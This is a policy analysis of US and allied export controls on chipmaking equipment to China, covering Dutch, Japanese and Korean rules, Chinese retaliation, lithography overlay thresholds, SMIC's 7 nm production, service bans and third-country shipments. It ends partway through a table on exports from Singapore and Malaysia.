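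EU members do face a legal obstacle to controlling exports by buyer. They have no equivalent of the Entity List and would have to use sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 governments. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer that its export controls apply to products, not companies. It can still treat buyers differently when it decides on a licence, since every application names the end user. But it can't block a sale of *unlisted* equipment on the grounds that the buyer is SMIC.

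Taiwan has restricted Chinese chip companies by name since June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its entity list. Japan could in principle extend its existing list, and officials told CSIS that they planned a separate one for military buyers. A fab that mainly makes commercial chips might not qualify for either list.

No ally shares BIS's view that helping to make advanced chips could amount to supporting WMD, so CSIS describes allied service controls as irrelevant to chipmaking. That is slightly too strong for the Netherlands, whose government told the lower house of parliament that the 2024 extension also covers services for the added machines, including specific spare parts. An ASML engineer may therefore need a licence to send parts or technical information for a listed machine. Servicing unlisted machines still requires no licence, even in an advanced fab.

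Japan had no foreign direct product rule in 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies could therefore legally move production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that they did. A toolmaker could in principle avoid export controls in the same way with a factory in Southeast Asia, unless American law applied there.

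### South Korea and its fabs in China

South Korea has toolmakers, but it matters to the coalition even more because its companies own fabs in China. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. CSIS estimates that the two companies invested more than $20 billion in Xi'an and Dalian in 2020 and 2021. These fabs need new machines and spare parts to stay competitive, and a countrywide control applies to them as much as to YMTC or CXMT.

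The United States has dealt with this through temporary permissions. In October 2022 it let both companies keep importing equipment for a year, and in 2023 it made the permission open-ended. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this arrangement at the end of the year, then replaced it with annual approvals for 2026. A company planning a fab that will run for decades would much prefer an open-ended permission. Annual approvals give the United States regular leverage over South Korea and limit how far the Chinese sites can advance.

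A Korean control would have to make a similar exception for Korean companies. That would be awkward to defend to Beijing, because it would show that the rule targeted Chinese companies. South Korea also sent about 60 percent of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, to China in 2022, although CSIS notes that this includes sales to foreign firms, such as Apple, that assemble products there.

South Korea is much stricter about know-how, where its commercial interest aligns with American policy. Companies need government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". In September 2024 police arrested two former Samsung employees on suspicion of stealing secrets, reportedly worth $3.2 billion, for a Chinese chipmaker. The 2024 change in Korean law allowed wider equipment controls, but by early 2025 the government had not used it to adopt controls like those of the Netherlands and Japan.

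### What cooperation costs the hosts

China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022, 26 percent in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. The company expects about 20 percent for 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Export controls explain only part of the fall since 2024, because Chinese fabs had stocked up earlier and AI demand has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, which shrinks China's share even if Chinese orders hold steady.

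Even at 20 percent of ASML's sales, China would still bring in a lot of money. If total sales in 2026 only matched the €32.7 billion of 2025, sales to China would be about €6.5 billion. At the company's average gross margin, they would produce roughly €3.5 billion in gross profit, or nearly three-quarters of what ASML spent on research and development in 2025.

Japanese firms depend on China even more. Tokyo Electron made over 40 percent of its sales there in the year to March 2025, and about half in the spring quarter of 2024. For Japan's equipment industry as a whole, CSIS puts China's share at around 50 percent in the first three quarters of 2024. DigiTimes reported in 2023 that the new Japanese rules would affect about ten suppliers and hurt Japanese toolmakers more than American or Dutch ones, because the Japanese firms had larger market shares in China.

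Japanese and Dutch sales to China grew strongly after the rules took effect, because the lists covered mainly advanced equipment while Chinese fabs were spending heavily on machines for older chips. Measurable lost sales were therefore small, and both governments may have agreed to the controls partly because they expected this. Their behaviour so far is weak evidence of what they would accept if a control took away a fifth or a half of a major company's revenue.

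The longer-term drawback is Chinese competition. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that tighter American legislation would speed up China's development of rival technology, as Zhang reports. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, but the same pressure led YMTC to replace its American suppliers. Dutch members of parliament raised another concern in 2026, asking their government whether a service ban could expose ASML and its suppliers to claims for breach of contract.

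### How China has hit back

China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned in a March 2023 interview that "China won't just swallow this". CSIS dates the interview to 2022, but the government's reply to parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), places it in 2023, less than two weeks after the Dutch announced their controls.

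On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their order, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips and in optics. Mayer Brown (2023) describes the move as potentially related to the Dutch controls. China refines nearly all the world's gallium, and its largest customers for the metal in 2022 were Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. China did not name a target, and its rules, like the Dutch ones, applied to every country. In December 2024, a day after BIS issued its new equipment rules, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025.

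In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This also hurt American allies. The Japanese carmaker Suzuki had to stop making one of its main models for lack of parts. Rare earths give China more leverage than gallium because so many industries use the magnets, and the lack of a very cheap component can shut down a car plant.

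**Pressure on Japan.** In 2024 Chinese officials warned Japan of retaliation if it further restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals, according to Bloomberg. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had dried up during a territorial dispute in 2010. When METI announced additions to its export controls in January 2025, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to military users in Japan. That dispute was over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, not chip equipment, but it showed how quickly China could act.

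The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, did more visible damage than any of the others. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use by the billion. BIS put its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the same restrictions, according to documents that a Dutch court later released.

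On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to firms like Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister used an emergency law from 1952 to take control of the company's major decisions. The minister cited signs that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. The government denied acting under American pressure. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged about 70 percent of its chips.

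Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America, and European carmakers were warning of stoppages. China began granting exemptions in November, after the American and Chinese presidents agreed a trade truce. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The company's Dutch and Chinese units remained in conflict, and in February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation into its management.

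China was retaliating here against the seizure of a company, not against controls on ASML, but the case still matters for those controls. An American rule helped set off the crisis, the Netherlands faced the retaliation, and the United States and China settled much of the dispute between themselves. A Dutch minister considering the next American request has good reason to ask who will bear the consequences if China objects.

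This pressure has not made the Netherlands or Japan withdraw any controls, and both extended their lists after the gallium and germanium restrictions. The pressure may have made them more cautious about what they added, but that is hard to observe from outside.

### What the United States offered, and threatened

Shared intelligence probably had the most influence in 2019, when the Dutch had no strong view of their own about lithography and little to lose from the decision. Its influence depends on trust, which has since weakened. By June 2026, a Dutch MP was asking about a report that the United States had accused ASML of selling EUV technology to China (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen*, 2026).

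The exemptions from American rules were worth more to the companies, because an exempt toolmaker deals only with its own government's licensing office, and that government still makes the final decision. But the United States was only offering relief from a burden it had created.

The three governments coordinated their timing poorly in 2023, and their rules took effect months apart. Coordination looked better in January 2025, when the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their extensions two days apart. Fairness was still a concern in the Netherlands. In a written question, a member of the Tweede Kamer complained that American firms had been free to sell China advanced etching equipment after the United States had pressed the Dutch over EUV. The member claimed that China could make advanced chips with older ASML machines only because of that equipment. Whether the equipment was essential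 is debatable, but it certainly helps a fab do without EUV.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure supply chains from minerals to AI data centres. Japan and South Korea signed its founding declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign there. The group could address the allies' biggest worry, because a country with other sources of gallium and rare earths has less to fear from China. But the declaration is not binding, and new mines and refineries take years to build. The declaration also does not compensate toolmakers for lost sales or commit members to help one that China singles out.

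American officials combined these offers with threats. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines it had sold before the controls. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, complained to Congress about allied backfilling and threatened unilateral action, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025).

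### Where Dutch and Japanese officials agree and disagree

The Dutch government accepts much of the American argument about security. Its announcement *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) quotes Reinette Klever, then trade minister, as saying that the 2024 extension was "for reasons of security". Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Dick Schoof said in January 2025 that the Netherlands and the United States "are aligned" on China policy.

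But the Dutch want something different from the controls than the United States does. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) quotes a letter to parliament that sets three goals for licensing: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. The list does not include holding back China's whole chip industry. The United States would endorse the first two goals. The third does not always favor restriction, because Chinese orders pay for ASML's research and a refusal may create a Chinese competitor.

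This explains why the Dutch insist on judging each application separately. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the policy "country-neutral", and its *Klever* (2025) stresses that the rules are not an export ban. The government also objects to having the decision made for it. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

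Japanese officials have been quieter in public. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the minister responsible for METI, said of the 2023 controls, "We do not have one particular country in mind." In February 2025 the Japanese and American leaders agreed to continue discussions on aligning their policies, including on export controls. That agreement leaves Japan free to decide what to list and whom to license. METI had explained in 2021 why this freedom matters. It wanted the chip industry to make Japan "strategically essential and strategically independent" in the contest between the United States and China. Japan would be less essential to China if it gave up the Chinese market entirely, and less independent if it let the United States write its rules.

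## Choosing which machines, parts and services to restrict

Dutch, Japanese and American officials define most restricted machines by technical limits, such as how fine a pattern a machine can print. A limit that is too loose still lets buyers get machines that make advanced chips, while one that is too strict also blocks machines for the ordinary chips in cars and washing machines. The limit is hardest to set for immersion DUV lithography, because fabs use the same machines to make both kinds of chip.

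### What one exposure can print

The Rayleigh criterion, CD = k₁ × λ / NA, gives line widths of 43 nm for immersion DUV and 12 nm for standard EUV if k₁ is 0.3 for both. In practice fabs get k₁ lower with immersion DUV than with EUV. With more realistic values, the results are:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.35 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 14 nm

Lines need gaps between them, so engineers often use the pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Lines 40 nm wide with 40 nm gaps have a pitch of 80 nm. Fabs can reduce k₁ by shaping the light and adjusting the mask, but k₁ cannot go below 0.25 for dense lines. Flaherty's *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment* gives a resolution of 38 nm for ASML's NXT:2000i, which implies a k₁ of about 0.27.

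The Dutch export order uses this formula as a legal test. It sets k₁ at 0.25 and covers DUV machines that score 45 nm or less, if they also meet a limit on accuracy. An immersion machine with an NA of 1.35 scores 36 nm. A machine that shines 193 nm light through air can't have an NA above 1, so it never scores below 48 nm. The 45 nm limit therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones. If the order had set k₁ at 0.35, the same immersion machine would have scored 50 nm and the order would not have covered it.

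### Finer lines from several passes

The tightest metal lines on a "7 nm" chip have a pitch of roughly 40 nm (the name doesn't refer to an actual line width). That is about half the smallest pitch that immersion DUV can print in one exposure, so a fab without EUV needs extra steps to print them.

In double patterning, the fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with resist again, and then prints the lines in between. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide but the second set lands 2.4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nm. A large enough error makes neighbouring lines touch, and the chip fails. Overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places one pattern on top of another, therefore matters as much as resolution for double patterning.

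Small differences in overlay can have large effects. Suppose that placement errors follow a bell curve, that a machine's overlay figure marks three standard deviations, and that the chip tolerates errors of up to 3 nm. A machine with 1.5 nm overlay then exceeds the tolerance about twice in a billion placements, while one with 2.4 nm overlay exceeds it about once in 5,700. Real errors don't fit a bell curve so neatly, and warped wafers make them worse.

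Quadruple patterning usually relies on a self-aligned method, which imec's *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL* describes:

1. The fab prints a set of core lines with one exposure.
2. It deposits a thin film over them and etches the film so that only the parts on the sides of each line remain.
3. It removes the core lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines.
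4. It repeats the deposition and etching with the walls as the new core lines, which doubles the number again.

A pitch of 80 nm becomes 20 nm. The Belgian research centre imec used an older ASML immersion model, the NXT:1970i, to print the core lines for an experimental 5 nm process.

The self-aligned method avoids lining up four separate exposures, but it produces only unbroken parallel lines. The fab has to cut these lines to form a circuit, which takes more exposures. At a pitch of 20 nm, each cut has to hit one line and miss its neighbours, so overlay still matters.

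These extra passes are expensive because the fab needs more lithography, etching and deposition machines for the same output. At 7 nm, one EUV exposure replaces about three immersion exposures. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum et al., 2016) reports that ASML raised the machine's speed from 250 to 275 wafers an hour, partly because multiple patterning required more exposures. At three exposures per layer, 275 wafers an hour falls to about 92, compared with 220 for a current EUV machine that needs only one.

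Each extra pass can also ruin chips. If ten layers each need two extra passes, and each pass ruins 1 percent of the chips, the fab loses about 18 percent of its output (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### The 1.5 nm and 2.4 nm limits

Both American and Dutch rules sort immersion machines by "dedicated chuck overlay", a measure of how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. Matching a pattern from a different machine is harder, so the figure represents a machine's best-case accuracy.

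The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set two limits in October 2023, and the Dutch order now uses the same numbers:

| Overlay | ASML models | Dutch licence required since | American approach in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nm or less | NXT:2000i and later | September 2023 | Countrywide control |
| Above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | September 2024 | Foreign-made machines controlled only for advanced-node production |

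ASML (2024) confirmed which models fall on each side. Neither Dutch entry covers an immersion machine with overlay worse than 2.4 nm, although American rules have covered older immersion models going to advanced fabs since December 2024.

Machines on both sides of the 1.5 nm limit can help make advanced chips. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the NXT:2000i and its successors can help make chips at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, while the NXT:1980i can reach 7 nm. De Graaf and his colleagues presented a version of the NXT:1980i for both 7 nm and 5 nm production, according to their paper's title. The limit looks like a compromise that blocked the best machines but left Chinese 28 nm fabs with a model they could still buy.

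When the Dutch government extended the licence requirement to the older models in 2024, it expected nine additional applications at first and five a year after that, according to the Staatscourant.

### How SMIC made 7 nm chips

Chipmakers already knew that 7 nm chips didn't require EUV. According to WikiChip, an online reference on chips, TSMC started 7 nm production with DUV in April 2018 and moved to EUV later. Some layers needed quadruple patterning.

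In 2022 the research firm TechInsights examined a bitcoin-mining chip and found that SMIC had made it with a 7 nm process. The move from 14 nm had taken SMIC two years, according to eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights*. TSMC took three years from 16 nm, and Samsung took five from 14 nm with a stop at 10 nm. The comparison somewhat overstates SMIC's achievement, because TSMC had already proved the route and SMIC's process had many similarities to TSMC's. SMIC also spaced some features more widely, which made the chip easier to print but reduced the number of transistors in a given area.

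SMIC could make 7 nm chips with equipment it had bought legally. Until September 2023, ASML could sell any of its immersion machines to China without a Dutch licence. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC's 7 nm lines widely use NXT:2000i-class machines, which now require a licence.

American equipment was also available. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and judged all other equipment case by case. Hardly any machine is uniquely required for those chips, because an etcher that works at 7 nm usually works at 28 nm too.

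The House Select Committee obtained figures from two toolmakers on their applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates:

| | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 196 | 66 |
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |

BIS approved more than four times as many applications as it denied. The data don't identify the machines, but the Committee thinks they were very likely not advanced. A 7 nm line also needs many ordinary machines, though, so these approvals may still have helped SMIC.

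In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights expected SMIC's 7 nm production capability to be "very limited". By 2023 SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei, though apparently with poor efficiency and yield.

The same techniques could let SMIC make more advanced chips. SemiWiki, an industry site, judged that 5 nm and even 3 nm chips were theoretically possible without EUV, but with steeply rising costs and much tighter restrictions on chip layout. So controls that deny EUV but leave a large stock of immersion machines in place make advanced chips scarcer and more expensive, without setting a firm limit on how small the features can get.

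### Limits for other machines

Etching and deposition machines have no single measure as useful as overlay, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has looked for jobs that only advanced fabs need to do. For example, in the newest transistors the gate surrounds thin strips of silicon. To free these strips, the fab has to etch away the silicon-germanium around them without damaging the silicon, which a 28 nm fab doesn't need to do. BIS controls wet-processing machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

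The first American list, in October 2022, was less precise. Companies pointed out that one entry covered a type of tungsten deposition machine that fabs had used for 90 nm chips for more than two decades. Another covered cobalt deposition machines that were common at 65 nm. In 2023 BIS rewrote the tungsten entry, dropped the cobalt one, and replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in many entries. The new wording exempts ordinary machines that could do an advanced job under unusual conditions, but it also gives toolmakers an incentive to describe a machine as designed for something else.

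A small change to a technical threshold can also affect which machines are restricted. The first Dutch order, in Staatscourant, covered certain deposition machines only if the vessel holding the starting chemical was designed for temperatures above 45 °C. The 2024 version lowered this to 30 °C, so a machine with a 40 °C vessel would meet the threshold for the first time. The Dutch government nevertheless said its technical changes that year clarified the existing measure.

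BIS agreed with a commenter that "node" had no consistent technical meaning, especially since multiple patterning lets a machine print finer features than its makers intended. The agency therefore tied the term to a 2016 industry roadmap. Exporters can check against that definition, but they still need honest information from the fab.

### Countrywide or factory by factory

Once officials define a machine, they must decide whether to restrict it for all of China or only for certain fabs. The decision depends mostly on whether fabs making older chips also need it.

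| Control | What it misses | Lawful sales it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Countrywide, on machines that only advanced fabs need | Shared machines, and models just outside the technical limit | Few |
| Countrywide, on shared machines such as immersion DUV | Machines already in China, and Chinese substitutes | Sales to every Chinese fab making older chips |
| Factory-specific, on shared machines | Fabs that officials haven't identified, and machines that move after delivery | Sales to restricted fabs, plus orders that cautious exporters refuse |

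The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acknowledged that factory-specific controls are hard for exporters. In 2023, companies asked it to publish a complete list of advanced fabs, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS said it preferred to name companies where it could, but that no list would be exhaustive and exporters would still have to investigate. Its rule applies to individual buildings because a company can run advanced and older production lines at the same site, so a machine could be legal in one building and forbidden in another.

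New companies can also take over the role of restricted ones. The House Select Committee found a possible example in Lam's sales. From 2023 to 2024, Lam's revenue from Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time fell by about $900 million, while its revenue from all the companies listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. Some of the new customers, such as SwaySure, had ties to Huawei and were not added to the Entity List until December 2024.

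The Committee suggests that Lam shifted sales from restricted companies to their substitutes. Perhaps the newer companies were building fabs and would have bought the machines anyway. In either case, the factory-specific control came after the deliveries. The Committee did not accuse Lam or any other toolmaker of breaking the law.

Factory-specific controls also work badly when allies don't apply them. The House Select Committee found that in 2024 the three big American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already on an American restricted list, 56 percent less by value than in 2022. ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and the two firms' combined sales to them had more than tripled. ASML's sales are weak evidence of lost American business, because American firms don't make lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's sales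 are more worrying for American firms, since it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. The figures also include sales to companies on Pentagon and Treasury lists, which don't restrict exports by themselves.

Countrywide controls avoid these problems but cost suppliers much more in lawful sales. Companies on a restricted list by February 2025 accounted for 45 percent of the Chinese revenue of four of the five largest toolmakers from 2022 to 2024. If the same share held for all five firms in 2024, about $21 billion of the $38 billion that China spent with them that year came from unlisted companies. A very broad countrywide ban would put most of that $21 billion at risk. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of those buyers would probably get licences and 2024 was an unusually strong year.

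American toolmakers also depend heavily on sales to China. In 2024 China accounted for 36 percent of Applied Materials' revenue, according to Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025). The three American firms still earned $19 billion there in 2025, Tom's Hardware reports.

The House Select Committee argues that toolmakers would recover lost sales because chipmakers elsewhere would build the capacity that China couldn't. It quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying there "could be a temporary hiccup" but demand would remain. This is plausible for chips that the world needs and can buy from several countries, but less so for fabs that China subsidises for self-sufficiency and that no other country would build.

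### How broad a countrywide control should be

In October 2025 the Committee recommended countrywide controls on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, and on shared machines that BIS already treats as chokepoints for advanced fabs. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) described the move from company-specific to countrywide bans as the main request in the Committee's report. A limit based on wafer size would be very hard to design around, because a fab can't easily switch to smaller wafers. But it would cover fabs making chips at around 90 nm and below, which make up most of the market.

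The main disagreement over such a broad ban is about how it would affect Chinese toolmakers. Opponents expect it to help them, because fabs that can't buy from Lam would have to buy from Naura. The Committee expects it to hurt them. Its reasoning is that when controls cover only a few machines, Chinese toolmakers can replace those first while the fabs import everything else. A ban on every machine would force them to replace all of them at once, and they would lose customers because many fabs would never open.

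The Committee's argument works only if the ban includes at least one machine that China can't replace. Immersion lithography machines are currently in that category. A fab with no lithography machine won't buy Chinese etchers either. But if allies refused to restrict lithography and the United States banned only etching and deposition machines, Chinese toolmakers would gain most of the abandoned market. The Committee partly recognises this problem by suggesting licences where a Chinese company already makes a comparable machine in quantity.

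A middle option is to restrict only immersion DUV machines countrywide and keep factory-specific controls for other equipment. This would target the machines China finds hardest to replace while still allowing most sales of etching and deposition equipment to older fabs. The MATCH Act's countrywide ban took roughly this approach after amendments in April 2026. ASML would bear most of the cost, which helps explain why the Dutch government objects more strongly than American toolmakers do.

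### Buying ahead of the rules

China spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee. Its share of the firms' worldwide revenue rose from about 25 to 39 percent over those two years. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024.

ASML's sales changed even more. The table shows the percentage of the machines it sold, by number, that went to China:

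| Type of lithography machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Applied to the 418 lithography systems that ASML sold in 2024, the last figure means that about 247 went to China.

Chinese orders closely tracked the export rules. Orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero once those machines needed a Dutch licence, while orders for the NXT:1980i, just on the permitted side of the 1.5 nm limit, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The Dutch restricted that model too in September 2024, but Chinese fabs had already bought large numbers of the machines.

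CSIS attributes the surge to stockpiling and finds that many of the machines were probably still uninstalled in 2024. In August 2024, a Lam executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. They were also buying spare parts early, which would help them withstand a later ban on servicing.

Stockpiling explains only part of the growth in China's spending. China's share of ASML's dry machines rose from 36 to 64 percent, although neither the Dutch nor the American overlay limits covered them. Chinese companies were also building many fabs for older chips, and a country's share can rise because other countries buy less. The sharp switch between immersion models is better evidence of a response to controls than the growth in total spending is.

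The timing of a control matters as much as the limit it sets. If a government announces a restriction on one model months in advance and leaves a close substitute available, buyers can stock up before the restriction takes effect and switch to the substitute afterwards. The early purchases also make 2024 a poor guide to what a countrywide ban would cost in later years, because fabs that have already stocked up will need fewer machines.

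### What engineers and spare parts do

ChinaTalk describes full-time staff from ASML and Tokyo Electron who work inside customers' fabs, where they calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. For example, an engineer has to replace the excimer laser that supplies a DUV machine's light when it wears out. Every wafer passes through lithography at least once for each layer, so one stopped machine can hold up a whole production line.

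Advanced fabs probably depend on this work more than older ones do. A machine whose overlay error drifts from 1.5 to 3 nm may still be good enough for many layers of a 28 nm chip, but not for double patterning at 7 nm.

Service teams also pass on knowledge. According to CSIS, toolmakers trained Chinese customers to get the most out of their machines, and before October 2022 they could help plan advanced fabs and fix production problems. Industry sources told CSIS that toolmakers sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Restricting services can therefore slow learning at a fab even if its machines keep running.

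American toolmakers such as Lam need a licence to service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still restricts the support Americans can give these fabs, and its end-use control covers the spare parts the companies would send. In 2023 BIS made clear that servicing includes installation. American firms can service fabs that make only older chips, unless another restriction applies to the customer.

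ASML and Tokyo Electron can continue servicing these fabs because BIS exempts equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, and neither government has a general ban on such servicing. However, ASML needs Dutch permission for some support for listed machines.

ASML's American parts are a partial exception. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, both linked to Huawei, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee reviewed. ASML could still send many parts from the Netherlands, and news reports cited by the Committee said it was upgrading its repair centre in Beijing.

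Allied companies earn a lot from servicing machines in China. ChinaTalk says it may be as much as 25 percent of their income. That looks too high for ASML, which expects all its sales in China, including new machines, to be about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

### Would a service ban stop the fabs?

Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think all the machines in China's most advanced fabs would be inoperable within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew their engineers and parts. This is most plausible for lithography, because China has no replacement for ASML's machines that is proven in volume production. ChinaTalk suggests losing those machines could end advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

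ChinaTalk itself expects a slower and less complete effect. Most of the field engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors. If their employers left, the fabs could hire them, probably at higher salaries. The engineers from the Netherlands who do some specialised repairs would be harder to replace. For parts, Chinese fabs could turn to domestic suppliers such as RSLaser, or to unauthorised vendors that copy leaked designs. Chinese etching and deposition machines are close enough to the frontier that fabs could gradually replace the foreign ones, even if the new machines were slower.

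American toolmakers have needed licences to service advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, but SMIC still made 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023. So losing the normal support of several major American suppliers didn't stop production within a year. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron had stayed, and BIS continued to approve some exports to SMIC, so the case provides little evidence of what would happen if every foreign supplier left.

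The effect of restricting spare parts probably depends on which parts fail. If a fifth of a fab's 100 lithography machines broke down each year for lack of a part it couldn't buy, only 51 would be running after three years. If the fab could strip each abandoned machine to repair three others, it would lose only 5 percent a year and still have about 86. Stripping machines works only if different parts fail on different machines, because a part that wears out on all of them, such as the laser, can't be salvaged from any.

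A service ban would be strongest if it concentrated on a few parts that wear out everywhere and have no Chinese substitute. It would need to cover the component makers as well as ASML, because otherwise Cymer or Gigaphoton might keep supplying lasers directly. The MATCH Act's language is unclear on this point, according to ChinaTalk.

Withdrawing service engineers also has a drawback, because they are among the few outsiders who can see what a fab is making. The House Select Committee wants toolmakers to inspect Chinese fabs routinely and check that permitted machines make only permitted chips. It also wants to require licences for servicing advanced fabs, with approvals only where the work protects the controlled equipment, as with some lithography machines. The two proposals are compatible if engineers leave the advanced fabs and keep visiting the older ones. But a Chinese fab has little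 reason to let inspectors in if it expects to lose its service contract soon.

### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese firms could eventually make export controls on chipmaking machines irrelevant by building their own, but they buy many of the parts abroad. The House Select Committee says that toolmakers often get half or more of their components from other companies, so restricting components could delay Chinese machines before they reach a fab.

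Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell parts and expert advice to Chinese toolmakers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then required licences for items used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. The rule initially covered even basic items such as screws and tubing. In 2023 BIS narrowed it to items on its control list, because Chinese firms could easily get the basic ones elsewhere.

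The rule distinguishes between using a machine and building one. If an American company sells a controlled valve to replace a worn one in a finished machine at a 28 nm fab, this rule doesn't apply. If Naura puts the same valve into a new etcher, the seller needs a licence, even if the etcher will only make older chips. BIS chose this broad approach because many machines for older chips can also help make advanced ones. Companies objected that the rule went far beyond advanced production, and that allies were very unlikely to adopt anything similar.

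BIS also had to avoid hurting American and allied toolmakers, which buy parts from factories in China. In 2023 it gave them a general licence to keep sending less sensitive items to those factories until the end of 2025, to give the toolmakers time to find other suppliers. Chinese toolmakers couldn't use the licence for their own machines, but the factories supplying foreign firms could still gain experience that might later help Chinese customers.

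CSIS found that revenue and research spending at Chinese toolmakers still grew very fast after the controls of 2022 and 2023, but somewhat more slowly than before. It considers the loss of foreign help one plausible reason. Another is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and temporarily bought fewer domestic ones.

Some Chinese toolmakers are well funded but lack good components. SiCarrier, a state-owned firm with close links to Huawei, raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. Another subsidiary, Yuliangsheng, has reportedly built a prototype DUV machine that SMIC is testing. According to the House Select Committee, Chinese toolmakers lack optics as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML and have looked for less efficient alternatives. Controls on precision optics might therefore slow them more than controls on common pumps or valves.

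Optics might also be easier to control than most parts, since so few companies make them. Many other components are small, sell in large quantities and have uses in other industries, so an exporter may not know that a part will end up in a chipmaking machine. The House Select Committee wants BIS to ask toolmakers, confidentially if necessary, which components matter most, and to update the list every year. At a November 2025 House subcommittee hearing on loopholes involving chipmaking machines and their components, McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, called for stronger controls. If Germany, Japan and other component suppliers do not join the controls, though, an American list would mainly help Chinese toolmakers decide which American parts to replace first.

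## How chipmaking equipment reaches restricted factories through third countries

China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025 and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, both records. The figures come from a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, republished in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. American toolmakers built much of this equipment in the two countries, and most of the sales were probably legal. But restricted fabs can get machines through third countries illegally, and customs totals don't separate legal sales from illegal ones.

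### Legal exports from Singapore and Malaysia

The 2024 figures below follow from the growth rates that KrASIA gives:

| Shipped to China from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
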